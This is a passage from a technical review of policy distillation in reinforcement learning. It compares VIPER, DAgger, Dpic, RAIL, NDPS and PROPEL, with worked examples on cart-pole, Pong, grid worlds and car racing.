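ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s, student's action)

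The loss ℓ is the return lost by letting the student choose one action before the teacher takes over again. Averaging ℓ over the states the student visits and multiplying by T gives exactly the return the student loses relative to the teacher. The argument is the same step-by-step handover as in DAgger's bound, but it uses the actual loss from each disagreement instead of the maximum u.

This loss is awkward to minimize directly, because it depends on which wrong action the student picks. VIPER therefore assumes the worst one. If the student agrees with the teacher, it loses nothing. If it disagrees, it loses at most

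w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

So w(s), the weight given earlier, is an upper limit on the price of a mistake in state s.

Suppose a cart-pole dataset has 1,000 states. In 996 of them the pole is nearly upright, and the two pushes have Q-values of 180 and 179.5, so each state has a weight of 0.5. In the other four the pole is about to fall, and the Q-values are 150 and 1, so each state has a weight of 149. A small tree, A, gets all the upright states right and all four falling states wrong. Another small tree, B, gets 100 upright states wrong and all the falling states right.

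| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the teacher | 0.4% | 10% |
| Total weight of its mistakes | 596 | 50 |
| DAgger's bound, uTε with u = 149 and T = 200 | 119 | 2,980 |
| Bound with VIPER's weights | 119 | 10 |

The last two rows assume that each tree's error rate stays the same in the states the tree itself reaches. Ordinary cloning ranks tree A higher, even though it drops the pole. With VIPER's weights, tree B ranks higher because its many mistakes do almost no harm.

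The full algorithm adds one step to DAgger:

1. Let the current policy play M episodes, starting with the teacher itself in the first round, and label each state with the teacher's action.
2. Add the labelled states to the dataset.
3. Draw a new training set from the dataset, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.
5. After N rounds, return the tree that does best in validation.

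In the example, step 3 raises the share of falling states from 0.4% to about 54%. The resampling lets VIPER use an ordinary tree algorithm without changing the algorithm's loss. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

### What the theory guarantees

Bastani and colleagues prove their guarantee for Q-DAgger, a version of the method that minimizes the weighted loss directly. The lost return is at most Tε plus a small term, where ε is now the average weighted loss of the best policy in the student's class, and there is no separate factor u. When a wrong action can forfeit the whole episode, u is proportional to T, so DAgger's bound grows as T² however accurate the student is in the dangerous states. Q-DAgger's bound grows only as T if the student is accurate in those states. If the tree is too small for that, ε can be as large as T, and Q-DAgger's bound also grows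 as T².

They also give an example in which the policy that agrees with the teacher more often earns less. The agent starts in the middle of a chain of states. Suppose there are nine states on each side, the episode lasts 30 steps, and the right end has a reward of 29.5. The teacher walks to the left end and then takes an action called "down", which leads to a reward of 30. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher nine times but never goes down, so it earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher at every step and earns 29.5.

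The first student disagrees with the teacher less often, but the second has a lower loss ℓ, because a single step to the right loses no reward as long as the teacher could still turn around. The example therefore supports using ℓ, but not the weights that VIPER actually uses. Those weights assume that the student's mistake is the worst available one, even where the likely mistake, going right, is harmless. In most of the chain, "down" is not available, and trying it ends the episode with no reward. The worst Q-value is then zero in every one of these states, so they all get the same weight of 30. Resampling with equal weights has no effect, so VIPER would select the student that earns nothing, just as DAgger would.

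VIPER departs from the theorem in other ways. One reviewer asked how its heuristics affect the theoretical result, and there isn't a clear answer. The theorem needs a convex loss and an online learning algorithm with a suitable guarantee. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, no such algorithm exists for decision trees, so VIPER runs greedy CART in every round, which may not find the best tree even for a fixed dataset. The number of rounds in the theorem grows with the square of the largest weight times the square of T. For the cart-pole example, this is almost 900 million before constants and logarithms, whereas 80 rounds were enough for Pong. The theorem is better read as a reason for choosing these weights than as a guarantee about any particular tree.

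A more practical problem arises with teachers that have no Q-values, for which VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. This has a justification for teachers trained with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for staying random where that does little harm, so the teacher is nearly indifferent when the choice doesn't matter. Other networks may still prefer one action in those states. Suppose a network picks its preferred push with probability 0.9 when the pole is upright and 0.999 when it is falling. The gaps between the logarithms are about 2.2 and 6.9. Resampling then loses most of its benefit, because the falling states make up only about 1% of the resampled data instead of 54%.

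The substitutes also make it harder to compare papers. Garrido-Merchán used the margin between the network's top two scores. He notes that the resampling is then the only difference from a tree trained with DAgger, and that this "VIPER" does not literally reproduce the original. VIPER results in different papers may therefore come from quite different resampling weights.

### Tree sizes in 2018 and since

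The original paper's best evidence for the weights comes from Pong, where the state consists of seven numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER and DAgger with maximum tree depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score (21 is perfect).

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
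| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The smaller trees were also faster to analyse with formal verification. Bastani and colleagues think the trees are smaller because VIPER concentrates on critical states. That is plausible, but the experiment covers only one game and doesn't isolate the cause. Another reviewer asked how common critical states are in standard control tasks, which matters because weighting can't help much if all states are about equally important.

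The other well-known result from 2018 is the half-cheetah tree described earlier, which had 9,757 nodes and nearly matched its teacher (4,014 against 4,189). *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) limited its Pong trees to a size of 80 and still got a perfect score, so the earlier tree's 769 nodes were not a minimum. For half-cheetah, the teachers have become much better, which has widened the gap. The distilled tree in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, limited to 1,024 leaves, had a return of 5,023, higher than the 2018 tree's. But its teacher scored 8,898, so the student kept only 56% of the teacher's return, compared with 96% in 2018. (The two versions of the task may differ, so the raw scores are only roughly comparable.) On the walking robot in the same paper, the tree scored 1,815 and its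 teacher 3,917. It isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the smaller trees and how much from the better teachers being harder to copy.

Tree size is mostly no longer a problem on easier tasks. The trees in the same paper scored 488 on cart-pole, where the teacher scored 500, and matched their teacher's 355 on a simulated swimmer. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MoËT, which divides the states among several trees, beats VIPER on both fidelity and reward. Some researchers still use weaker methods and large trees. The cloned trees for communicating agents, mentioned at the start of this section, have about 1,800 tests each at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20.

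### Giving each action its own cost

Dpic, a method by Li and colleagues, fixes the weakness shown in the chain example. VIPER gives each state a single weight, so it penalizes every wrong action in that state equally. Suppose a car can steer left, steer right or brake, with Q-values of 100, 99 and 0. VIPER applies a penalty of 100 to any action other than "left", even though "right" is nearly as good. Dpic uses the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), to penalize each action by how much worse it is than "left", which is 1 for "right" and 100 for "brake". A small tree can then merge states where steering either way is fine and use its tests to pick out states where it has to avoid braking.

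Dpic works from recorded teacher episodes and doesn't query the teacher on the student's states. The identity behind VIPER holds only for the student's own states, so this is an approximation, and it is accurate only if the two policies visit similar places. A small tree may well go somewhere else. Li and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty α for any disagreement, and the tree minimizes

Σ [ −A(s, tree's action) + α × (1 if the tree disagrees with the teacher, otherwise 0) ]

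Standard tree algorithms need a small change to do this. If a test leaves both branches with the same best action as before, it doesn't reduce the total cost. A greedy algorithm therefore has no basis for choosing among such tests, even though some may be useful first steps towards a later split. Li and colleagues instead score each test by the entropy of the costs, which changes even when the best action doesn't.

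The penalty was essential for small trees. On 200-step cart-pole with at most three nodes, Dpic scored 17.8 without it and 175.7 with it, the same as ordinary cloning. With seven nodes, Dpic scored 112.5 without the penalty and 194.0 with it, while cloning scored 167.8. With 31 nodes, Dpic did best without the penalty, at 199.2.

Li and colleagues report that their methods had the highest return in 15 of 18 combinations of task and tree size. This overstates the advantage, because they compared four variants of their own with three other methods and chose α by the return. They also applied VIPER's resampling to recorded teacher episodes, without collecting any states from the student, and it did worse than ordinary cloning in 13 of the 18 cases. Many of the differences were small, but there is no sign here that VIPER's weights help much without the DAgger part.

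The result on Pong is more convincing. With trees limited to a size of 80 and data only from the teacher, VIPER's weights gave a score of −7.6, while Dpic's costs gave 21.0. Full VIPER, which also collects the states the student visits, did about as well as Dpic. But Dpic's tree visited states much more like the teacher's, at a distance of 0.087 on a standard measure for comparing distributions, compared with 0.345 for VIPER. This similarity would matter for a surrogate but not for a replacement. Li and colleagues also tried a fighting game and a driving simulator, where Dpic did slightly better than cloning, but by margins much smaller than the variation between episodes.

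Dispoto and colleagues do something similar for linear policies. Their method, EXPLAIN, also learns from a fixed set of teacher episodes. Its objective has an advantage term and a penalty for differences from the teacher's action probabilities. Because a linear policy can change smoothly, they can optimize both terms by gradient descent.

Dispoto and colleagues derive this objective from a lower bound on the student's return, but the bound mainly serves as motivation. It multiplies the squared difference between the policies by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 495,000 when γ = 0.99. With a factor this large, the bound guarantees almost nothing unless the policies are practically identical. In the experiments, they set the coefficient by hand to a small value, such as 0.01.

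The advantage term helped on a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, where about four actions produce nearly the same force. Cloning tries to reproduce the teacher's exact choice among them, and a linear policy wastes its limited capacity on the attempt. The advantages show that the choice makes no difference. With three, five or ten teacher episodes, adding the term gave a higher average return and less variation between runs. This is a fair demonstration of the idea, although the task was designed to have the problem that the method solves. On a task where a car has to build up speed to leave a valley, small errors matter little, and cloning alone was good enough.

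They also applied EXPLAIN to a trading agent. The linear policy amounted to buying when the best bids were for more units than the best offers, and selling short when they were for fewer. This simple, intuitive rule was profitable in the simulation, which had no transaction costs.

### Adding noise to the teacher's actions

An easier way to collect mistakes is to add random noise to the teacher's actions while it plays and record how it recovers. Each state must be labeled with the action the teacher intended, not the noisy action that was carried out. This noise is useful because it changes which states appear in the data but leaves the labels correct, unlike the harmful noise that Sriraman and colleagues studied.

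Adding noise to the teacher's actions during data collection goes back at least to *DART* (2017). *DART* adjusts the noise to match the errors of the trained student. With too little noise, the recordings look like ordinary teacher play, and with too much, they fill up with situations the student would never get into. On a simulated humanoid, DART needed up to three times less computation than the alternatives. The noise reduced the teacher's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger had to run earned 80% less than the teacher. On a real robot, the larger drop could mean many more falls.

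Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, used noisy teacher episodes to train a decision tree for a version of cart-pole with continuous forces. The tree had a maximum depth of 7 and kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as its teacher did. However, each leaf can output only one force, so the tree kept switching abruptly between pushing left and right. This "chattering" doesn't reduce the return in the simulator, but it could wear out a real motor.

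This is weak evidence that the noise itself helps. The work was a Master's seminar project that tested one easy task and did not compare the method with DAgger or with cloning without noise. Al-Tamari and Kadour also gave the tree a hand-made input that adds the pole's angle to a multiple of its angular velocity. The linear rule earlier in this report shows that this combination nearly solves cart-pole by itself, so the tree might have done just as well on recordings without noise. They also wrongly say in their stability analysis that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, but an episode ends at 0.209.

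Adding random noise to the teacher's actions also can't fully replace training on the student's own states. A small tree makes the same mistake every time it reaches the same leaf, so its mistakes aren't random. Mario kept getting stuck against walls for this reason, and a teacher with slightly noisy actions might rarely end up there. When the teacher is a network and the task runs in a simulator, labels for the student's states take almost no effort to collect, so DAgger or VIPER is usually the better choice. Noise makes more sense when the teacher is a person, or when letting a half-trained student control the system would be dangerous.

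## Teachers that a simple student cannot copy

Copying works best when the teacher is realizable, meaning that some policy in the student's class chooses the teacher's action in every state. For example, a decision tree with one test can exactly copy a cart-pole network that always pushes the cart in the direction the pole leans. If the network switches actions along a slanted or curved boundary, no finite tree that tests one input at a time can match it exactly, though a large tree can come close.

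The imitation gap is the difference in return between the teacher and the student trained to imitate it. It has two parts:

imitation gap = (teacher's return − best student's return) + (best student's return − imitator's return)

Here, "the best student" means the policy with the highest return in the student's class. Only the first part is due to the student's simplicity. The second part arises because the policy that best imitates the teacher may not be the best student.

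Vos and Verwer's eight-leaf comparison, in which VIPER copied an optimal policy with a score of 1, gives a rough idea of both parts.

| Task | Best tree found | VIPER's tree | Lost to tree size | Lost to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in a 3D grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.52 | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

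The solver ran out of time on the last two tasks, so better trees may exist for them. If they do, imitation accounts for an even larger share of the loss. In the tiger task, VIPER's tree did worse than random play although its teacher was perfect.

A teacher can be hard to copy exactly without making the student perform worse. In the 3D grid, a tool that reproduces the optimal policy exactly needed 68 decision nodes, but a tree with seven earned just as much. In an inventory task with 100 possible actions, VIPER's tree scored 1.00, even though a tree with eight leaves can use at most eight of those actions.

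### A teacher that goes left at the goal

Kohler and colleagues use the two-by-two grid described earlier to show how imitation can pick the wrong tree. At the goal, the agent earns 1 for every step and stays put whatever it does, so all four actions are optimal there. Suppose the teacher goes left at the goal. It then uses three different actions across the grid, but a tree with one test has only two leaves, so no such tree can copy the teacher.

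The optimal one-test tree given earlier is still available, and the table compares it with a bad one.

| Cell | Teacher | "Down" tree: right if x ≤ 1, otherwise down | "Left" tree: right if x ≤ 1, otherwise left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | right | right | right |
| Bottom left | right | right | right |
| Top right | down | down | left |
| Bottom right (goal) | left | down | left |

Each tree agrees with the teacher in three of the four cells. But the training data come from the teacher's play, and the teacher spends most of its time at the goal. In 100 steps from the top left, it chooses right once, down once and left 98 times. The left tree agrees with 99 of these decisions, and the down tree with two. Yet the down tree earns the maximum return, while the left tree moves back and forth between the two top cells forever and earns nothing.

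Weighting the mistakes by Q-values helps, but only if the states include those the student visits. With γ = 0.99, going left from the top right lowers the return by about 2 out of a possible 99, because the teacher could take over and repair the mistake within two steps. This situation comes up once in the teacher's own episodes, but the left tree gets into it every second step. The tree's discounted losses add up to 98, which is everything it could have earned from the top left.

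Kohler and colleagues used Q-learning to train teachers on this grid, 100 times for each of two ways of breaking ties between equally good actions. One picks the first action in a fixed order, as many implementations do, and the other picks at random. The teachers learned to act optimally either way. With the fixed order, the most common teacher was the one that goes left at the goal, and DAgger and VIPER recovered an optimal one-test tree less often than with random tie-breaking, where VIPER found one almost every time.

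In principle, VIPER should avoid this problem. All actions at the goal have the same value, so exact Q-values would give the goal zero weight and its "left" labels would drop out of the training set. But the experiment used estimated Q-values, and Q-learning gives poor estimates for actions it has rarely tried, so the goal probably kept some weight.

Exact ties between actions are unusual in a trained network, but near-ties are common, such as between pushing left and pushing right when the pole in cart-pole is upright. A small tree can therefore copy one network much better than another with the same return. It makes sense to distil several teachers and keep the tree with the highest return, instead of distilling only the teacher that scored best.

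### What querying the teacher can guarantee

A teacher's Q-value for an action is the return expected if the teacher takes over after that action. A student that can't act as the teacher would from then on may get a much lower return. The usual term for a teacher outside the student's policy class is "misspecification". *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can bring a peg close to a hole but can't insert it as a person would, because it lacks a sense of touch. Moving towards the hole may therefore be a bad decision for the robot, even though it is a good one for the person.

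Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, works out how much this can matter. If the teacher is realizable, an algorithm called AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger that uses Q-values, needs only about

H² × log|Π| / ε²

episodes to get within ε of the teacher's return. H is the number of steps per episode, |Π| is again the size of the student's class, and returns lie between 0 and 1. If the teacher is not realizable, there are tasks where the number of queries grows with |Π| itself instead of its logarithm.

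The proof uses roughly the following task. There are two actions at each step, and every policy in the student's class is a fixed sequence of moves. One secret sequence earns a reward of 1. Every other sequence leads to a random room, out of about 2^H, where one of two buttons gives a reward of 1. The teacher picks the right button in every room, so it earns 1 by any route, and its Q-values for the early moves are all equal and contain no information about the secret sequence. The student can't store the right button for every room, so it has to search for the sequence.

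With H = 40, there are about 550 billion sequences, and finding a policy within 1/4 of the best return takes on the order of that many queries. With a realizable teacher and a class of the same size, the formula gives about 700,000 episodes, ignoring constants. The secret sequence earns exactly as much as the teacher, so the student's class contains a perfect policy, and the only difficulty is finding it.

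This task was designed as a worst case, and most control tasks are presumably not like it, since VIPER often works. But the 12 × 12 frozen lake has a milder version of the problem, because the teacher's best route runs through an area that a small decision tree can't cross safely.

Li's result is a limit on data. A faster computer doesn't help, because the answers to a small number of queries don't contain the secret. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite it as showing that "computationally efficient" imitation is impossible without further assumptions, but they measure efficiency by interactions with the environment, not computing time.

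A student that already knows how the environment responds to every action can instead use STILE, an algorithm from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues that looks for the policy whose states and actions are distributed most like the teacher's. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log|Π|, but it is hard to run because it compares every pair of policies in the class. The roughly one million depth-2 cart-pole trees counted earlier would make about 500 billion pairs.

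*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) separates the limits of data from the limits of computation more sharply. It studies learning from recorded episodes only, and measures the distance between two policies by comparing the probabilities they give to whole episodes. Cloning with the log loss avoids compounding errors when some student can match the teacher exactly. When none can, and the closest student is at a squared distance d from the teacher, cloning can return a student at a squared distance of about H × d, where H is the episode length, even with unlimited data.

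A different estimator removes the factor H using the same recordings, so the data are sufficient. But it has to compare candidate policies over whole episodes, which is impractical for large classes. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the factor for one simple class of models. When there are only two actions, an efficient algorithm can divide H by any constant chosen in advance, but the computing time rises steeply with that constant.

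They also show that every method that adds up a separate loss for each step has the factor H in the worst case. But in their example, the closest student is at a distance of only 2^(−H), so even H times that distance is negligible.

Log loss has a more practical drawback for trees. An ordinary tree gives probability 1 to one action and 0 to the rest, so a single disagreement with the teacher makes the loss infinite. Rohatgi and colleagues fix this by mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm. This requires the teacher's action probabilities, which are usually available when the teacher is a neural network.

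Guarantees based on similarity to the teacher are of little use in the grid example. The optimal tree and the teacher take different actions at the goal, where both spend almost all their time. On the measure that STILE uses, they are 1.96 apart out of a maximum of 2, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to about 590, even though the largest possible return is 100. A guarantee that the student comes close to the best return available in its class would be more useful, but Li's construction rules that out for any method that makes few queries.

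Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a guarantee that doesn't require the student's class to contain the teacher, with a loss that grows only linearly with episode length. The guarantee depends on a condition they call approximate policy completeness. Roughly, wherever the current policy could gain by changing its actions in the teacher's states, some policy in the student's class must achieve nearly the same gain. This must hold for every policy in the class and every reward function under consideration. A large network might satisfy this condition, but a small tree probably won't, because changing one leaf changes the action in many states.

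The other finding is easier to apply. Training from the teacher's states wastes effort if the student can't reach those states or can't continue from them. It is often better to include states visited by a weaker policy that the student could follow. When the student is a tree, DAgger and VIPER already do something like this by collecting states the student visits.

### Too few leaves or too little information

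A student may be unable to copy its teacher because it is too small or because it lacks information that the teacher uses. If two states look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, no student, however large, can match the teacher in both.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, tested both problems in a traffic simulator where 11 vehicles try not to collide at junctions. They used two hand-written controllers as teachers, so they knew in advance what a tree could copy. One was a decision tree with 39 leaves and six input features. The other took more vehicles into account and adjusted speed by a continuous feedback rule, which no finite tree can reproduce exactly.

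The students received 308 candidate features instead of the six. Bewley and colleagues generated them by combining simple operations such as "find the next junction" and "subtract two speeds", and the tree algorithm had to find the useful ones. Even after substantial pruning, the trees were within 0.25 percentage points of the accuracy of a tree given the right six features from the start.

The trees could not represent the second controller, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Their accuracy levelled off at about 97.5%. When the trees controlled the vehicles, they averaged three or four failures (collisions or traffic jams) in 100 episodes, compared with one or two for trees that copied the first controller.

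Poor inputs did far more damage. Bewley and colleagues trained another tree on the distance, direction, speed and heading of nearby vehicles, which someone unfamiliar with the task might reasonably choose but which contain nothing about junctions. The tree was less accurate and failed completely at driving. A tree with the right candidate features but trained only on the smallest track also failed completely, which suggests that a lack of varied training data can look much like a lack of information.

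The causes are fairly easy to tell apart in practice. If a much larger tree trained on the same inputs agrees with the teacher on new states, the original tree was too small. If the larger tree still disagrees, but agrees once it is given the teacher's inputs, the original inputs lacked information the teacher uses.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) ran this kind of test with neural networks in *RAIL*. In their TunnelVision task, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and never has to turn. The student sees only the three cells in front of it, so it has to turn to look before it moves. The teacher never demonstrates turning to look, and students succeeded in only 12% of episodes when trained by cloning and 15% with DAgger. When the student got the teacher's observations, both methods succeeded every time.

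As in the grid, a good student policy existed. Reinforcement learning on the student's own observations, without a teacher, succeeded in 100% of episodes. When training combined the reward with a penalty for departing from the teacher, the success rate was 0%.

### Training the teacher to be copyable

Instead of repairing the student afterwards, one can change the teacher. RAIL does this by hiding from the teacher whatever the student can't observe:

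1. Play with the current policy, and record both the teacher's and the student's observation of every state.
2. Train two encoders, which are networks that turn these observations into vectors. The two vectors for the same state should match, and vectors for different states should differ.
3. Freeze the encoders, and improve the policy by reinforcement learning with the teacher's vectors as its input.
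4. Repeat, and at the end run the same policy on the student's vectors.

Information that only the teacher has doesn't help the vectors match, so the encoders tend to drop it. Mammadov and colleagues checked this in a task called Corners, in which the agent must reach one of four corners and only the teacher knows which. A separate network given the teacher's vectors predicted the target corner correctly 25.4% of the time, which is about chance, but recovered the agent's position every time.

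Freezing the encoders in step 3 is essential. When reinforcement learning could change them too, the private information came back, and the student's success rate in Corners fell from 100% to 28%.

| Task | Ordinary teacher | Student by cloning | Student by DAgger | Student by RAIL | Student by reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
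| CollectHealth | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| QuarterCheetah | 2,187 | −268 | −484 | 2,510 | 1,824 |

In CollectHealth, the agent gathers boxes in a 3D room, and the student has to find them with a camera. QuarterCheetah uses the half-cheetah robot, and the student sees only the right half of each image. The QuarterCheetah row gives returns, and the other rows give success rates.

An earlier version of the method had similar results on two of these tasks. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) reports that it raised the student's success rate from 0.19 with cloning to 1.00 in TunnelVision, and from 0.47 to 0.98 in CollectHealth. In the same tests, SITT, which penalizes the teacher for acting in ways the student can't match, reached 0.72 and 0.51. In the later paper, this penalty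 cut the teacher's own return in QuarterCheetah to 963.

These results clearly show that the ordinary teachers were the problem, but they are weaker evidence that RAIL's teacher is worth having, because training on reward alone worked equally well on Corners and TunnelVision. The QuarterCheetah comparison also seems to overstate RAIL's advantage. RAIL's restricted teacher scored 2,628, more than the ordinary teacher with full information, which suggests that the ordinary teacher was poorly trained. Mammadov and colleagues had to lower the ordinary teacher's learning rate to keep training from collapsing.

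A teacher can also be hard to copy for less obvious reasons. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a simulated robotics competition, which placed second of 16 teams. Their teachers were scripted routines that could read exact object positions from the simulator. Their students were small, memoryless networks, one per task, that worked from a camera image and the arm's joint positions. The teachers nearly always succeeded, but on the hardest task, fitting a letter-shaped peg into a slot with about 4 mm to spare, the first student succeeded in only 13 of 80 trials.

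The team calls a teacher imitable if it takes the same action in states that the student can't tell apart and its safety margins are larger than the student's errors. They then traced individual failures to violations of these conditions.

- The peg teacher paused for up to 25 steps to let the arm settle. The student had no clock, so every moment of the pause looked the same, and it often stayed still until time ran out. One network failed all 240 of its trials. The team cut the pauses to three steps.
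- In a switch-pressing task, the teacher always started its push from 4 cm above the switch. The student learned to move down 4 cm instead of looking for the switch, so when it started 10 mm off, it also finished about 11 mm off. Varying the starting height, together with shorter pauses, raised its success from 439 to 497 out of 500. The new dataset was also twice as large.
- The peg teacher always gripped the peg exactly where it planned to. The student's grip was often a few millimetres off, and it had never seen how to recover. The team added imperfect grips, deliberate misalignments and corrections of the student's own mistakes.

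Some of the corrections then conflicted with the ordinary demonstrations. After taking over, the teacher first raised the arm by 2 cm, while the demonstrations moved it straight down. The student hovered where the two movements cancelled out, which accounted for 48 of 83 failures in one test. Failures to grasp the peg fell from 88 to 11 in 480 trials after the team had the teacher continue from the arm's current height and added one more round of corrections.

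The official score on the peg task rose from 0.44 to 0.82 with the same network and 32% more data, and later to 0.88. More data can't explain all of this, because one version solved 61 of 80 trials, compared with its predecessor's 34, despite training on 6% fewer episodes. But the team usually changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much each fix contributed. Some improvements in the team's own tests disappeared in the official scoring.

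### How far this carries over to trees

The students in these experiments lacked information, or the memory to keep it, rather than capacity. A tree distilled from a cart-pole network usually does lack capacity. It receives the same four numbers as its teacher but has too few leaves to use them in the same way. RAIL would help little here, because there is no private information for the encoders to remove. The resulting teacher could be just as hard for a small tree to copy as an ordinary teacher.

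The lesson does apply when people give the tree different inputs from the network, which they often do to make the tree easier to read. For example, the network may learn from pixels or coordinates while the tree gets a few relations such as "the agent faces the key". If those relations leave out something the network uses, the tree is in the same position as the student in TunnelVision. The simplest remedy is to train the teacher on the tree's inputs. This needs no shared encoders, and if the teacher then does badly, the chosen inputs are probably inadequate for the tree too.

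The competition team's two conditions also have rough counterparts for trees. All the states in one leaf get the same action, so a teacher is easier to copy if it acts the same way across large, simple regions. But nobody knows which states will share a leaf until the tree exists, whereas a camera's blind spots are known beforehand. One would have to train the teacher and the tree together and penalize their disagreements, as SITT does, which may lower the teacher's return. The second condition carries over more directly. A tree's coarse thresholds constantly produce small errors, so a teacher that leaves wide margins for error and shows how to recover should be a better example than one that acts with great precision.

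There is little direct evidence that any of this holds for trees. The four-cell grid shows that changing an arbitrary choice in the teacher can make a small tree succeed where it had failed, but the RAIL and competition results all come from neural networks. PROPEL, the 2019 method by Verma and colleagues, addresses the gap between teacher and student by repeatedly restarting the network from what a program can already do.

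## Alternating between improving a neural policy and copying it into a program

PROPEL builds on neurally directed program search (NDPS), an earlier method whose teacher never changes. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced NDPS for a setting in which a person supplies a task and a small programming language, and the learner looks for the program in that language with the highest return.

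The main test was TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator. The policy receives 29 sensor readings and sets the accelerator and steering. The teacher is a network trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions.

### A language for driving

An NDPS program can look back at earlier sensor readings. Its "peek" operation returns one reading from a sensor's history, and "fold" combines several, for instance by adding the last five. The rest of the language is arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else.

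Too many programs fit this description to search them all, so the person also supplies a sketch, a template that narrows the choice. The racing sketch allows only PID controllers and if-statements that switch between them. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is a standard way to move a reading towards a target, using the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the error is changing. The search still chooses the sensors, most of the constants and the conditions for switching, but the sketch already contains a good deal of knowledge about how to drive.

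NDPS found this accelerator program on a track called Aalborg (rewritten here in plainer notation):

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

error = target - rpm
accelerator = (3.97 * error
               + 0.01 * sum_of_last_five_errors
               + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm))
```

The track position is 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges. The first four lines set a target for the engine speed, rpm, which ranges from 0 to 1. The target is slightly higher when the car is almost exactly on the centre line. The next line calculates how far the engine speed is below the target, and the last three turn this into an acceleration command. If the car is off the centre line and the engine speed has been steady at 0.34, the first term is 3.97 × 0.06, about 0.24, the second adds 0.003, and the third is zero, so the car accelerates gently. If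 the engine speed has just risen from 0.335 to 0.34, the third term is about −0.24 and cancels the other two.

For most of the lap, the program acts as a single PID controller with a target of 0.40. The central strip is only a thousandth of the track's width, or 1 cm on a track 10 metres wide, so the car can rarely stay inside it for long. Saying that the program slows the car when it drifts off centre would therefore be misleading.

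### How NDPS searches

1. Record the neural driver for one lap.
2. Generate a pool of programs that roughly imitate it, drive with each, and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program to collect more labelled data, as in DAgger.
4. List programs with a similar structure, giving priority to short ones. Fit their constants to the network's actions with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try. Keep the program closest to the network.
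5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

This search uses imitation to guide each step and reward to choose its starting point and when to stop. Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives lap times in seconds, and "none" means no program finished the race within 12 hours of searching.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 54.3 | 109.7 |
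| NDPS | 61.6 | 158.9 |
| NDPS without if-statements | 61.6 | 165.1 |
| Program search without a teacher | 127.1 | none |
| NDPS without the program's own laps in the data | none | none |
| NDPS without the sketch | none | none |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. The if-statements made almost no difference on the easier track, where the published program's central strip is ten times narrower still. The teacher and the sketch mattered much more.

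The program also steered more smoothly. On CG-Speedway-1, its steering commands had a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the network. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over several steps, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This bound is useful for the engine, but it doesn't guarantee that the car stays on the track.

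### How PROPEL changes the teacher

NDPS has to copy whatever driving style the network happened to learn, even if no PID program can reproduce it. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this fixed teacher with one built around the current program. Their method, PROPEL, works as follows:

1. Start from a program π, either hand-written or copied from a trained network.
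2. Create a network f with random weights, and let the car follow π(s) + c × f(s), where c is a small constant.
3. Keep π fixed, and train f on reward with a policy gradient algorithm such as DDPG.
4. Use the sum as a teacher, and fit a new program to it with DAgger.
5. Throw f away, and return to step 2 with the new program.

(The paper calls the constant λ, but it isn't the teacher weight defined earlier.) Suppose the program steers by 0.20 in a bend, the trained network outputs −0.5, and c is 0.1. The car then steers by 0.15. If that earns more reward, the next program should steer slightly less in such bends.

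Since c is small, the teacher never moves far from what the student can already do. This should keep the imitation gap small in each round, although a useful correction may still be too complicated for a program to copy. The network also doesn't have to learn to drive from scratch, because it only adjusts the driving the program already does.

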